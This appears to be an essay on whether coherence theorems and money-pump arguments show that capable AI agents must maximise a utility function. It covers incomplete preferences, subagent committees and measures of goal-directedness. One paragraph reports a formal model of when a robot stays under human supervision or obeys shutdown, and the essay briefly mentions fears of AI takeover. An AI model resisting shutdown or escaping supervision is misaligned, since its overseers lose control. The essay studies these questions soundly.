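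An agent can follow a dominated strategy without meeting a cunning trader. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator with $1.2 million, who has to choose between a $1 million liver transplant for a sick child, $500,000 to maintain an MRI machine, and some smaller items. Suppose that saving lives is all she cares about, and that she buys the transplant while turning down equipment that would save ten lives for the same money. She has then wasted nine lives. If she has spent the money as well as possible, there must be some price X such that she bought everything that saved a life for less than X and nothing that cost more. (This is exact only if she can spend in small portions. With large items, the best use of a fixed budget sometimes leaves out a bargain that doesn't fit.)

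### Two money pumps

Yudkowsky's simplest case is someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, she pays for a ride to San Francisco, then one to San Jose, then one back to Berkeley, so she has spent three fares to end up where she started. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to rank San Francisco above Berkeley, San Jose above San Francisco, and Berkeley above San Jose, which would make Berkeley's utility greater than itself.

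The money pump in this form works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Someone who knows the whole route in advance can see that going on to San Jose means paying again to return to Berkeley. So she stops in San Francisco, which she prefers to Berkeley.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, gives a version in which she loses money even though she knows every offer in advance. She starts in San Francisco. A trader first offers to go away for a dollar. If she refuses, he offers a free ride to Berkeley, and if she refuses that, a free ride to San Jose. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would go to San Jose, since she prefers it to San Francisco. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between Berkeley and San Jose, and she would take Berkeley. So at the first offer she is choosing between Berkeley and San Francisco with a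 dollar less. She pays the dollar, as long as she prefers San Francisco to Berkeley by more than that. Yet she could have stayed in San Francisco for free by refusing all three offers.

The other pump in the talk comes from a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais put forward as a challenge to expected utility. Would you rather have

- 1A: $1 million for certain, or
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing?

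Most people, according to Yudkowsky, take the certain million. Now halve both chances:

- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, or
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million.

Here most people take 2B. To see that no utility function allows both choices, set the utility of nothing at 0, which we may do because the zero point is arbitrary. Choosing 1A over 1B requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million).

Choosing 2B over 2A requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides gives

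0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million),

which is the opposite. The axiom at fault is independence. The second pair of options is just the first pair behind a coin flip, where heads means that you play the first game and tails means that you get nothing. So 2A is {½ 1A, ½ nothing} and 2B is {½ 1B, ½ nothing}. By independence, mixing both options with the same chance of the same third thing can't change which is better.

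Yudkowsky uses a switch to show how the contradiction can lose you money. Before the coin flip, the switch is set to A, so you face 2A. You prefer 2B, so you pay a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, you face 1B, and because you prefer the certain million, you pay another cent to move the switch back. You have spent two cents to end up where you would have been if you had left the switch alone. If the coin lands tails, you have lost only the first cent, but you gained nothing from it.

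This pump also fails against someone who foresees that she will switch back, because she has no reason to pay the first cent. Gustafsson repairs it by starting her with 2B. A trader offers to leave her alone if she pays him a cent. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer to swap her 90% chance of $5 million for the certain million. She knows she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay now amounts to holding 2A. She prefers 2B less a cent to 2A, so she pays. She could have kept 2B for free by refusing both offers, so she is a cent worse off however the coin lands.

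One defence of her is that getting nothing after giving up a certain million feels worse than getting nothing in an ordinary gamble, so the two are different outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* allows us to distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise we could describe any behaviour as maximising something. A second defence is that she could decide beforehand to hold on to 2B and stick to that decision. This saves her cent, but if the coin lands heads she has to turn down a million dollars that she wants more than the gamble. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against the preference one has at the moment of choice.

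### Preferences with gaps

The two pumps work against agents whose preferences are circular or reverse, but they don't show that preferences must be complete. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the theorems usually cited for the second premise proves it, and that the problem begins with the assumption of completeness.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they don't involve losses. "Dutch book" theorems do concern sure losses from bets, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics comes closest to supporting the argument. Roughly, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances the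 agent might face. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions of their own.

Completeness is a substantive requirement, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Either way, the agent will choose something if it has to, but the two cases differ when one option is slightly improved. If you are indifferent between two ten-dollar bills, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. If you can't choose between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, adding a dollar to the Austin trip probably won't make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have a *preferential gap*, meaning that you neither prefer one trip nor are exactly indifferent between them. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, and no utility function represents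 its preferences. The function would have to give the two trips equal utility, since you prefer neither, but then the extra dollar would break the tie.

*Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if you were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers that nobody has yet typed in. So you don't have a gap just because you haven't compared the trips yet. You have one only if you would still rank neither trip at least as high as the other after comparing them.

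A trader may be able to pump money from an agent with a gap in its preferences. Suppose the agent prefers the Austin trip (A) to the same trip with a dollar less (A-minus), but can't compare either with the Boston trip (B). If it starts with A and the trader offers B in exchange, it may accept, because it has no preference against the swap. It may then trade B for A-minus for the same reason. It would end up with A-minus, although it could have kept A.

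The traveller in San Francisco had to pay, given her preferences and her foresight, but this agent could refuse either trade without going against any preference. Thornley proposed a rule that makes it reliably refuse one of them, which is that it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent won't accept A-minus, so it keeps B. It has no preference between A and B, so by its own standards it has lost nothing.

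This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaves Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Every option ahead was therefore worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X. Petersen (2023) worked out a formal version of this way of avoiding exploitation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Petersen alongside Thornley.

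One drawback of the rule is that the agent's choices depend on its past. If two travellers with the same preferences both face a choice between B and A-minus, the one who gave up A has to keep B, while the one who never had A may take either. An observer who sees only the present options can't predict what they will do. The agent also has to remember what it turned down, so a machine that handed a half-finished negotiation to a copy without its records would again be vulnerable to the money pump. The agent must also foresee which options it will have later. If the traveller swaps Austin for Boston and the airline unexpectedly cancels the Boston flight, leaving only Austin less one dollar or Austin less two, the rule forbids both remaining options.

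Yudkowsky disagreed and offered to supply the assumptions that the complete class theorem needs. He argued that an agent with circular preferences will pay a penny for every step around the circle. If an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, since an agent with no preference wouldn't object. Thornley answered that the first argument rules out only cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity, and that an agent following Thornley's rule would object to the swap that completes a loss. Yudkowsky then compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. He asked for a concrete example of an incoherent agent that steers the future effectively and still avoids dominated strategies. Thornley thought the rock was a poor comparison because we can represent it as indifferent between everything.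 His example was any agent, however powerful, with a preferential gap between A and B.

Thornley was right about the logic, because Yudkowsky never produced a loss that the rule fails to prevent. But the request for a concrete case was fair, because a single gap makes little difference to what an agent does. For example, an agent that swaps A for B and then refuses A-minus behaves, in that episode, just like one that prefers B to both. Thornley conceded this point but replied that agents can have any number of gaps, and that many gaps together may lead to very different behaviour.

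An agent with intransitive preferences can lose money even if those preferences contain no cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may pick C, then pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. If it knew about the trades in advance, it would pick A at the start and lose nothing. Thornley made this reply himself, but he also said he had become less convinced that one should assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI systems will do. This doubt matters for his own rule, which relies on the same assumption.

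### Whether refused options should still count

*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that the simple pump for completeness is weak, partly because the trader might just end up having swapped Boston for Austin. It offers a more elaborate one. The traveller holds the free Austin trip, and a trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Austin less $1
2. Austin less $2
3. Boston
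4. Boston less $1

If she refuses them all, she keeps Austin for free. She knows all this in advance and is cautious, so she avoids any path that could turn out worse but not better.

At the fourth offer, she has a gap between Austin and Boston less $1, so she might choose either. At the third offer, refusing Boston could therefore leave her with Boston less $1 and can't get her anything she prefers to Boston, so she would accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between Austin less $2 and Boston. She has a gap there too, so she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could thus leave her with Austin less $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to Austin less $1, so she accepts it and pays a dollar for a trip she already had.

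Under Thornley's rule, the traveller can safely refuse all four offers. If she has refused Boston, she won't take Boston less $1, and if she has refused Austin less $1, she won't take Austin less $2. Gustafsson considers a closely related rule, that one should follow an adopted plan unless one prefers to deviate. He grants that his pump fails if rationality requires this, but he doesn't think it does. By the fourth offer, the traveller can no longer get Boston at full value. Her earlier refusal is a sunk cost, and it is hard to see why it should stop her from choosing Boston less $1, which she doesn't like any less than Austin. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational for an agent to choose depends only on the options still open to it.

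This is a reasonable view about what rationality requires, and many people who have read about sunk costs will share it. But it gives less support to the argument about AI, because premise 2 is about what an agent is liable to do. An agent that consistently applies Thornley's rule won't lose the dollar, whether or not it would be irrational to break the rule. So even if Gustafsson is right that rational preferences are complete, a competent machine could have incomplete preferences and never lose anything as a result. The argument about AI would also have to show that competent agents will ignore the options they have turned down. Money pumps can't show this, since ignoring those options is what exposes an agent to the loss. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI will behave, but he doesn't defend this.

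### Committees that make deals

Another argument for completeness, which doesn't involve a trader, treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. The agent prefers A to B when all the members do, and has a gap when they disagree. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used this picture in *Why Subagents?* (2019) to explain how a system could lack a utility function and still not be exploitable. His *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the members would have reason to make deals, and that these deals would tend to remove the gaps.

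Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that a committee has two members and that one of two projects is about to come up, with equal probability. The first project is worth +3 to Ann and −1 to Ben, and the second −1 to Ann and +3 to Ben. If they wait and see, one of them will veto whichever project arrives, and both get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either project, each can expect

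½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1.

Ann and Ben both prefer the agreement, so a committee without it follows a plan that is worse by every member's standards. Once they have agreed, the committee accepts each project, just as an agent maximising the sum of their utilities would. More generally, if the members can also use lotteries to make decisions, any plan for which no alternative would be better for every member maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

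I think this is a better argument than the money pump, because Thornley's rule doesn't answer it. The rule tells an agent what to avoid after turning something down, while the committee loses by failing to plan. But an agent with incomplete preferences can make a plan and keep to it. When the first project arrives, the committee as a whole has no preference against accepting it, so it can keep to the deal without going against its preferences. Within the situations it has planned for, it will act like an expected-utility maximiser. Its preferences don't determine which utility function it will act on, because many different weights would give both members a gain. When something comes up that the deal didn't cover, its preferences are still incomplete. Incomplete preferences therefore matter less than Thornley's objection suggests for an agent that can foresee nearly everything, and more for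 one in what Savage would have called a large world.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They conclude that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but cannot be represented by a single utility function.

### Would a competent agent avoid every pump?

The first premise, that competent agents avoid dominated strategies, sounds close to a definition of competence. Bales sets out the best case for it. People will work hard to make AI systems capable, developers and markets will drop the less capable ones, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these pressures should reduce exploitability. Bales accepts this, but doubts that they would make a system immune to every money pump.

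Company boards are one reason for doubt. They operate under heavy commercial pressure, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob for Z over X. The board has circular preferences although none of its members does. Democracies can end up in the same position as governments change. Presumably these institutions survive because the weakness seldom costs them much, or because voting has advantages that outweigh it. (This supports chaosmage's remark that institutions can be smarter than their members, if not in a way that makes them coherent.)

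To money-pump an AI that has circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone has to know about the preferences, want to exploit them, and have some of the mineral. Bales adds that most real exploitation has little to do with the structure of the victim's preferences. Fraudsters lie, employers and states use their power, and investors profit from knowing more than others. An agent that satisfied every axiom would still be exposed to all of these. Events can also lead an agent round a circle without anyone intending it, as may happen to the traveller between three cities, but to avoid this the agent needs to be consistent only in the situations it is likely to meet.

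An agent may also lack the preferences that a money pump requires. Gustafsson assumes that if you prefer one thing to another, you would pay some small amount to get it instead. Bales notes that one might deny that a finite system has preferences this fine-grained. A pump also works only if the agent minds the loss. If the traveller between the three cities values the rides more than the money, going round in a circle isn't a dominated strategy for her.

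Coherence also has disadvantages. Effort that goes into removing inconsistencies could go into teaching a system to understand financial markets, which might protect it better. Maximising expected utility exactly, or behaving as if one did, is computationally intractable when the agent distinguishes between many possible states of the world. An incoherent AI may also prefer not to have a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any successor with consistent preferences must drop one of these. A successor that prefers A to C will use resources to get A instead of C, even though its predecessor prefers C.

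Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits. It still seems right that competition and training push AI systems to behave like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that come up often or where someone is likely to exploit them, though nobody has measured how strong the push is. But this weaker premise doesn't show that a competent agent must have a utility function, since an agent could be consistent about everything it commonly deals with and inconsistent about the rest.

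### Objectives without an exchange rate

Some researchers think incompleteness is desirable, whether or not competence would remove it. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator cared only about the number of lives saved, so a single price per life could describe good spending. A real medical system also has to consider how long people live, how well they live, and whether they can have children. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that there may be no acceptable exchange rate between such objectives, and that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should therefore not have utility functions.

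His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of the results he uses, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, involves four populations:

- W1 is a population of very happy people.
- W2 consists of the same people, slightly happier, plus a great many others whose lives are barely worth living.
- W3 has as many people as W2, all equally well off, at a level just above that of the worst-off in W2.
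- W4 has as many people as W3, all slightly better off, but still with lives barely worth living.

W2 seems no worse than W1, since everyone in W1 is better off in W2 and the additional lives are worth living. W3 seems at least as good as W2 because everyone in it is equally well off, provided the worse-off group in W2 is large enough. W4 is better than W3. But most people also judge W1 to be at least as good as W4. These judgments form a circle, like the three cities, so no utility function is consistent with all of them.

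Eckersley proposes to replace some of the links with gaps, so that the system treats certain outcomes as incommensurable. He proves that at least two gaps are needed. If only the comparison between W4 and W1 were uncertain, the other three links would still make W4 better than W1 by transitivity, so that comparison wouldn't be uncertain. He admits it isn't obvious what a system should do when it reaches a gap. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, or look for a clearly better action, but he considers none of these ideal.

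Some philosophers resist the argument by giving up one of the four judgments. Eckersley replies that people disagree so much about which one to give up that building a choice into a machine would be irresponsible. This is an argument about what AI systems should be like, and a competent system could still turn out otherwise. But it does weaken the idea that a gap is just a defect to be repaired, because if the people a machine acts for are torn, the gap may accurately represent their views.

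*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) treats this idea more formally, using a game in which a robot has to learn what a human wants from her choices and may act on its own, do nothing, or defer to her. In this model, the robot always stays under the human's supervision if she is fully rational. If she is only boundedly rational, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

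Developers commonly train language models by showing people pairs of answers and making them pick the better one. A person who can't compare the two answers has no way to say so, and she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a robot learning from her choices, although she answered as honestly as she could. They conclude that the robot has to be able to represent incomplete preferences. This result is about gaps in the human's preferences, so it isn't evidence that capable agents have gaps of their own. But a robot whose only aim is to carry out her preferences will inherit whatever gaps they have.

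The same paper also gives up continuity. Benavoli and colleagues want a robot to obey an instruction to shut down no matter how valuable its current task is. With ordinary utilities, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh the instruction, so they use *lexicographic* utilities. These put obedience first, just as the safety-first rule puts safety first, and they violate continuity for the same reason.

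Money-pump arguments are weak against such rules. Suppose an agent won't accept even a tiny chance of disaster in return for a lesser benefit. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and another to remove a risk of one in a billion. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, since a trader can collect a fixed sum while giving up next to nothing. But the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed. Bales sees no reason to assume that an advanced AI would avoid paying. A swindler might threaten it with infinite harm to get £100, but the agent would have to consider whether the threat is a lie and whether there is a better way to spend £100 on preventing infinite harm.

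### What the pumps secure

| Condition | Does violating it lead to a sure loss? | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No circular preferences | Yes, even with foresight | The agent will pay a little for what it prefers, and chooses by its present preferences among the options still open |
| Full transitivity | Yes, if preferences are complete | The same, plus completeness |
| Independence, against reversals like Allais's | Yes, even with foresight | The same as for circular preferences |
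| Independence in the full form that the theorem needs | Yes, if preferences are complete | The same, plus completeness and transitivity |
| Completeness | Only if the agent ignores the options it has turned down | The agent has no rule like Thornley's |
| Continuity | No | – |

Money pumps give a competent agent a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, and preferences that reverse as in the Allais case, as long as it is likely to meet situations that exploit them. But they don't give it a reason to be able to compare every pair of options, or to be willing to give up anything it cares about for enough of something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs all four axioms, so an agent could avoid every sure loss described here and still not be representable as maximizing expected utility.

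## Whether one utility function can describe any agent

No utility function over cities fits a traveller with circular preferences between three of them. But a utility function over whole journeys fits her perfectly if it gives 1 to the round trip through all three cities and 0 to every other journey. By that standard, she got what she paid for. People do want round trips. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an airline hasn't exploited you by selling you a flight to Paris and then a flight home.

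In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applied this idea to every possible agent. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch left or right. There are eight possible histories of three twitches. If the robot twitches left, right, left, it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven.

To cover situations that never came up, Shah defines the function step by step:

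U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Here h is everything that has happened so far. The agent earns 1 at every step, and an agent that acted differently would earn less. The construction also works for Shah's other examples: an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and one that follows a huge table of actions filled in at random.

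This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern. Most of their axioms concern lotteries, and there are none here because each action leads to one known history. The axioms then require little more than a ranking without cycles, which is easy to construct by placing the history the agent chose above all the others.

Some utility function can describe any agent, so saying that one describes a particular agent tells us nothing about it. Shah used this point against an argument that very capable AI must be dangerous because it will look like an expected-utility maximiser. The twitching robot looks like one too. He thinks people actually fear *goal-directed* behaviour, a term he leaves to intuition but which roughly means consistently acting to bring about certain results. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that follows from facts about the people who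 build AI, not from any theorem about preferences.

A similar problem came up in the comments under chaosmage's post. Dagon suggested that people have a utility function at any given moment, but that it changes over time. Lumifer asked how such a model is useful if you can't estimate the function well and it can change at any time. The claim is informative about an agent only if it restricts which functions count.

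### States and histories

One restriction is to define utility over states of the world at a single moment rather than over histories. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines this restriction, under which each state has a fixed value and a coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected total of present and future value.

The claim can be false if the utility function must be over states. If the traveller who pays to go round the three cities cared only about her money and which city she was in, she would do better to stay in the city she valued most. Her round trip is therefore evidence against a utility function over states, but not against one over histories.

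The restriction also excludes sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Anyone who cares about keeping promises also cares about the past as well as the present.

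Including a record of the past in each state might repair this, but the more of the past a state contains, the more it resembles a history, and the closer we get to Shah's construction. We may be there already, because the traveller returns to her first city slightly older and with memories of the trip. Strictly speaking, she is in a new state, so she hasn't gone round in a circle.

In everyday life we ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, most people would call that inconsistent, even though you now remember having refused. Ngo's point is that no coherence theorem tells us which differences to ignore. *Money-Pump Arguments* meets the same difficulty by distinguishing outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference, which is again a standard from outside the theorem. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal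 coherence to predict real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. (He later lost confidence in the two definitions he had compared, but not in the broad argument.)

The theorems don't specify the outcomes, but we can use any distinctions we like in a description, provided it is short enough to be useful.

### What makes a description worth having

A useful description of an agent lets you predict choices you haven't seen. Shah's function can't do this, because you can't work out its value for tomorrow's twitch until you know what the twitch will be.

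We can measure this by length. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices, each between two known options. A plain list of the choices needs at most 1,000 bits, one for each choice. Shah's function contains that list, so it is no shorter. Now suppose a 100-bit utility function predicts every choice correctly. There are 2^1000 possible sequences of choices but fewer than 2^101 descriptions of 100 bits or less. If the choices were coin flips, the chance that any of those descriptions would fit them all is therefore less than 2^(−899).

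The function doesn't have to be right every time, since we can add a list of its mistakes. The following totals leave out the few bits needed to give the number of mistakes.

| Choices predicted correctly | Function | List of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| 900 | 100 bits | about 464 bits | about 564 bits |
| 600 | 100 bits | about 966 bits | about 1,066 bits |

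A function that gets 900 choices right saves almost half the bits in the original list. One that gets 600 right does better than guessing but takes more bits to describe than it saves.

A short description of behavior isn't necessarily a utility function, though. "It twitches again" and "it picks the action starting with A" are both very short. A reply to Shah, posted on LessWrong in December 2019, used this to separate the twitching robot from agents with goals. A program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and select the one to which Shah's function gives a 1, but it would be longer and its predictions would be no better. With a chess program, thinking about goals does help. You could in principle predict its next move by working through its code on paper, but in most situations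 it is far easier to ask what you would do if you wanted to win.

The same test applies to chaosmage's suggestion that simpler animals fit utility functions better than people do. Oscar Cunningham replied with the example of the Sphex wasp, which leaves a paralysed insect at the entrance of its nest while it checks inside. If an experimenter moves the insect a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the nest again, and it may repeat this many times. A fixed routine predicts this behaviour better than a utility function that rewards the survival of the wasp's young, which would predict that the wasp takes the insect inside. Simple animals may therefore be easy to predict without resembling utility maximisers.

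Shah doubted that this kind of test shows anything about danger. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things, but it would be silly for them to worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to a test based on what a particular observer finds easiest, but it has less force against program length, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows. The choice of programming language still matters, but switching between any two languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can compute the shortest program, so we can only compare the descriptions that someone has thought of.

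To have content, Yudkowsky's prediction should be that some fairly short utility function, over outcomes we could recognise, will predict advanced agents' behaviour better than other short descriptions do. The theorems don't establish this, so it needs other support.

### Where the pressure comes from

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. An agent may look consistent from outside while its internal preferences conflict. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We expect only the second car to drive off, once the couple has settled the argument.

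Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. We could always invent a preference that makes this sensible, such as a love of talking to gym salespeople. But if the program wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting a dollar a week. It then has a reason to change by its own preferences, and the people who built it have a reason to change it too.

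Grace guesses that such changes would leave the agent close to where it started, but with fewer conflicts. If it is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, than to come to value one exact sequence of purchases. It would then waste less effort working against itself, and so pursue its goals more forcefully. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise finds some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, but agrees with Shah that coherence is compatible with any behaviour.

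Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It also affects only agents that already have preferences, and a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator has none to reconcile. Grace tentatively suggests that something inside an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But an agent with such preferences is already goal-directed to some degree. Her argument therefore makes it plausible that weak goals will become stronger, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have weak goals in the first place.

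Training might explain why an agent would avoid going round in circles. In a recent comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky complained that the post misses how the argument works in practice. If developers train an AI by grading the outcomes of its actions, strategies that go round in circles will get worse grades. Natural selection does something similar to animals. You can suppose that the agent prefers that particular sequence of events, but this won't improve its grades.

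Other commenters replied that this adds to the original argument the premise that the agent cares about outcomes. A coherence theorem doesn't establish that premise, though training on outcomes may well make it true. One of them described a class of teenagers playing at stock trading who care only about getting the prices to show their favourite numbers, not about how much pretend money they end up with. They would pass up many easy profits. Someone answered that those teenagers would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded coherently would then dominate the market.

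Both sides are partly right, because the second reply works only if an agent needs money to keep going. The premise about training makes Yudkowsky's argument much stronger, but it also makes the argument depend on what developers reward. Training that rewards certain results gives an AI a reason to pursue them efficiently. It is much weaker evidence of what the AI will do in situations the training never covered, and it doesn't show that one utility function describes its behavior there too.

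### One function and many wants

Even if one short function does describe an agent, the agent needn't be single-minded. Cunningham gives the example of a shopper whose utility is √oranges + √apples, so she splits her ten pieces of fruit evenly between the two.

She chooses a balance because the square roots make each additional apple or orange worth less than the one before. The fifth of either fruit adds √5 − √4 ≈ 0.24, and a sixth would add only √6 − √5 ≈ 0.21. Swapping her fifth apple for a sixth orange would therefore lose more than it gained, so she stops at five of each.

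The same function can also produce choices that look like a change of mind. Suppose she has eight oranges at home and no apples, and is buying ten more pieces of fruit. Her best choice is one orange and nine apples, which gives her nine of each. On another day she has eight apples and no oranges, so she buys nine oranges and one apple. Someone who saw only her shopping basket might conclude that her goal had reversed, although her utility function never changed.

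Chaosmage's claim that an AI with one unchanging function has one unchanging goal is right only if "goal" means the whole function. The function must specify how much of one want makes up for a given loss of another, in every situation it covers. This requirement rules out agents with gaps in their preferences, but it isn't the narrowness that chaosmage had in mind.

### What a good fit leaves open

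Even if a short utility function predicts an agent's choices well, we may not know what the agent wants. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. They show that many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour.

A chess player who loses every game within twenty moves might want to win but play terribly, or he might want to lose and be good at losing. The second explanation becomes the first if you reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. The two reversals cancel out, so the moves are the same. The player might also want nothing, with a planner that produces those moves whatever the reward.

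Choosing the shortest explanation, which helped with the twitching robot, doesn't work here, because reversing two signs takes hardly any extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would find reasonable for a human, which separates what she wants from the mistakes she makes, may well be more complicated than the absurd ones. To choose between them we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and we can't get those by watching her. All the pairs predict the same next move, so we don't have to choose if we only want to predict what she does, but to help her we need to know whether she wants to win or lose.

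A short utility function may also be impossible to maximise in practice. Suppose an agent must decide whether to include each of 100 items in a plan, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, possible plans. If the value of a plan is just the sum of the values of its items, the agent can consider each item separately and needs only 100 decisions. But if the items affect each other's value, it may have to consider them in combination, and for many such functions nobody knows a method that always finds the best plan quickly.

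*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2022) builds this limit into decision theory by requiring that an agent's choices be computable in a feasible amount of time. Under standard assumptions from complexity theory, an agent that meets this requirement and also satisfies the expected-utility axioms must behave as if it used some form of choice bracketing. The simplest form is narrow bracketing, which means making each choice without regard to the others. An agent whose preferences can't be separated this way can sometimes satisfy them better with shortcuts that look irrational to an observer.

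This is a difficulty for the idea of one function that covers everything a general agent does. A single function is attractive because it can account for how a choice in one domain affects the value of choices in another, but those same interactions can make it infeasible to maximise. A capable agent may therefore have good reason to depart from the axioms, even if it has plenty of computing power and knows exactly what it wants.

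In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski questions a more basic part of the usual picture, the assumption that an agent must assign numbers to complete worlds, each specified down to the last detail. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button at some point in an endless future. Its utility is 1 for worlds where someone ever presses the button and 0 for worlds where nobody does. A program that examines a world moment by moment can confirm that someone has pressed the button, but it can never confirm that nobody will, because it would have to look through all of time. So no program can calculate this utility function, although the goal is easy to understand.

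Demski prefers an approach due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which gives values directly to events such as "someone presses the button". The values of different events have to fit together. For example, suppose you think there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and you value a rainy day at 2 and a dry one at 10. Then the value of "it rains or it doesn't" has to be

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6.

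An agent can satisfy such conditions without considering a complete world. For example, it can care about tables without a theory of what they are made of. This keeps most of what is attractive about expected utility, so Demski isn't defending incoherence. But Shah's construction needs complete histories, which Demski thinks an agent can do without. An agent that assigns values only to events it can think about is limited to the distinctions it can draw.

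### Measuring goal-directedness

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) builds on an earlier test by Orseau and colleagues, which calculates the probability that a system is an "agent" with goals rather than a "device". The test follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom having a goal largely means being well described as having one. Orseau and colleagues tried it only on small grid worlds.

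Xu and Rivera start from policies, which are rules that specify what to do in each state. Any policy is the best one for some reward function, as Shah showed. But some policies are best, or nearly best, for many reward functions, and others for very few. To measure the difference, imagine producing policies in two ways. One way is to choose a reward function at random and find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The other is just to choose a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

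G(π) = P(π if we optimise a random reward) / P(π if we choose at random).

The toy environments have ten states with four actions in each, so there are 4^10 policies, or about 1.05 million. If optimising random rewards produced a certain policy once in every 10,000 attempts, that would be about 105 times as often as choosing policies at random, so the policy's score would be about 105. A policy of mostly twitching should get a low score, because it does well under few reward functions.

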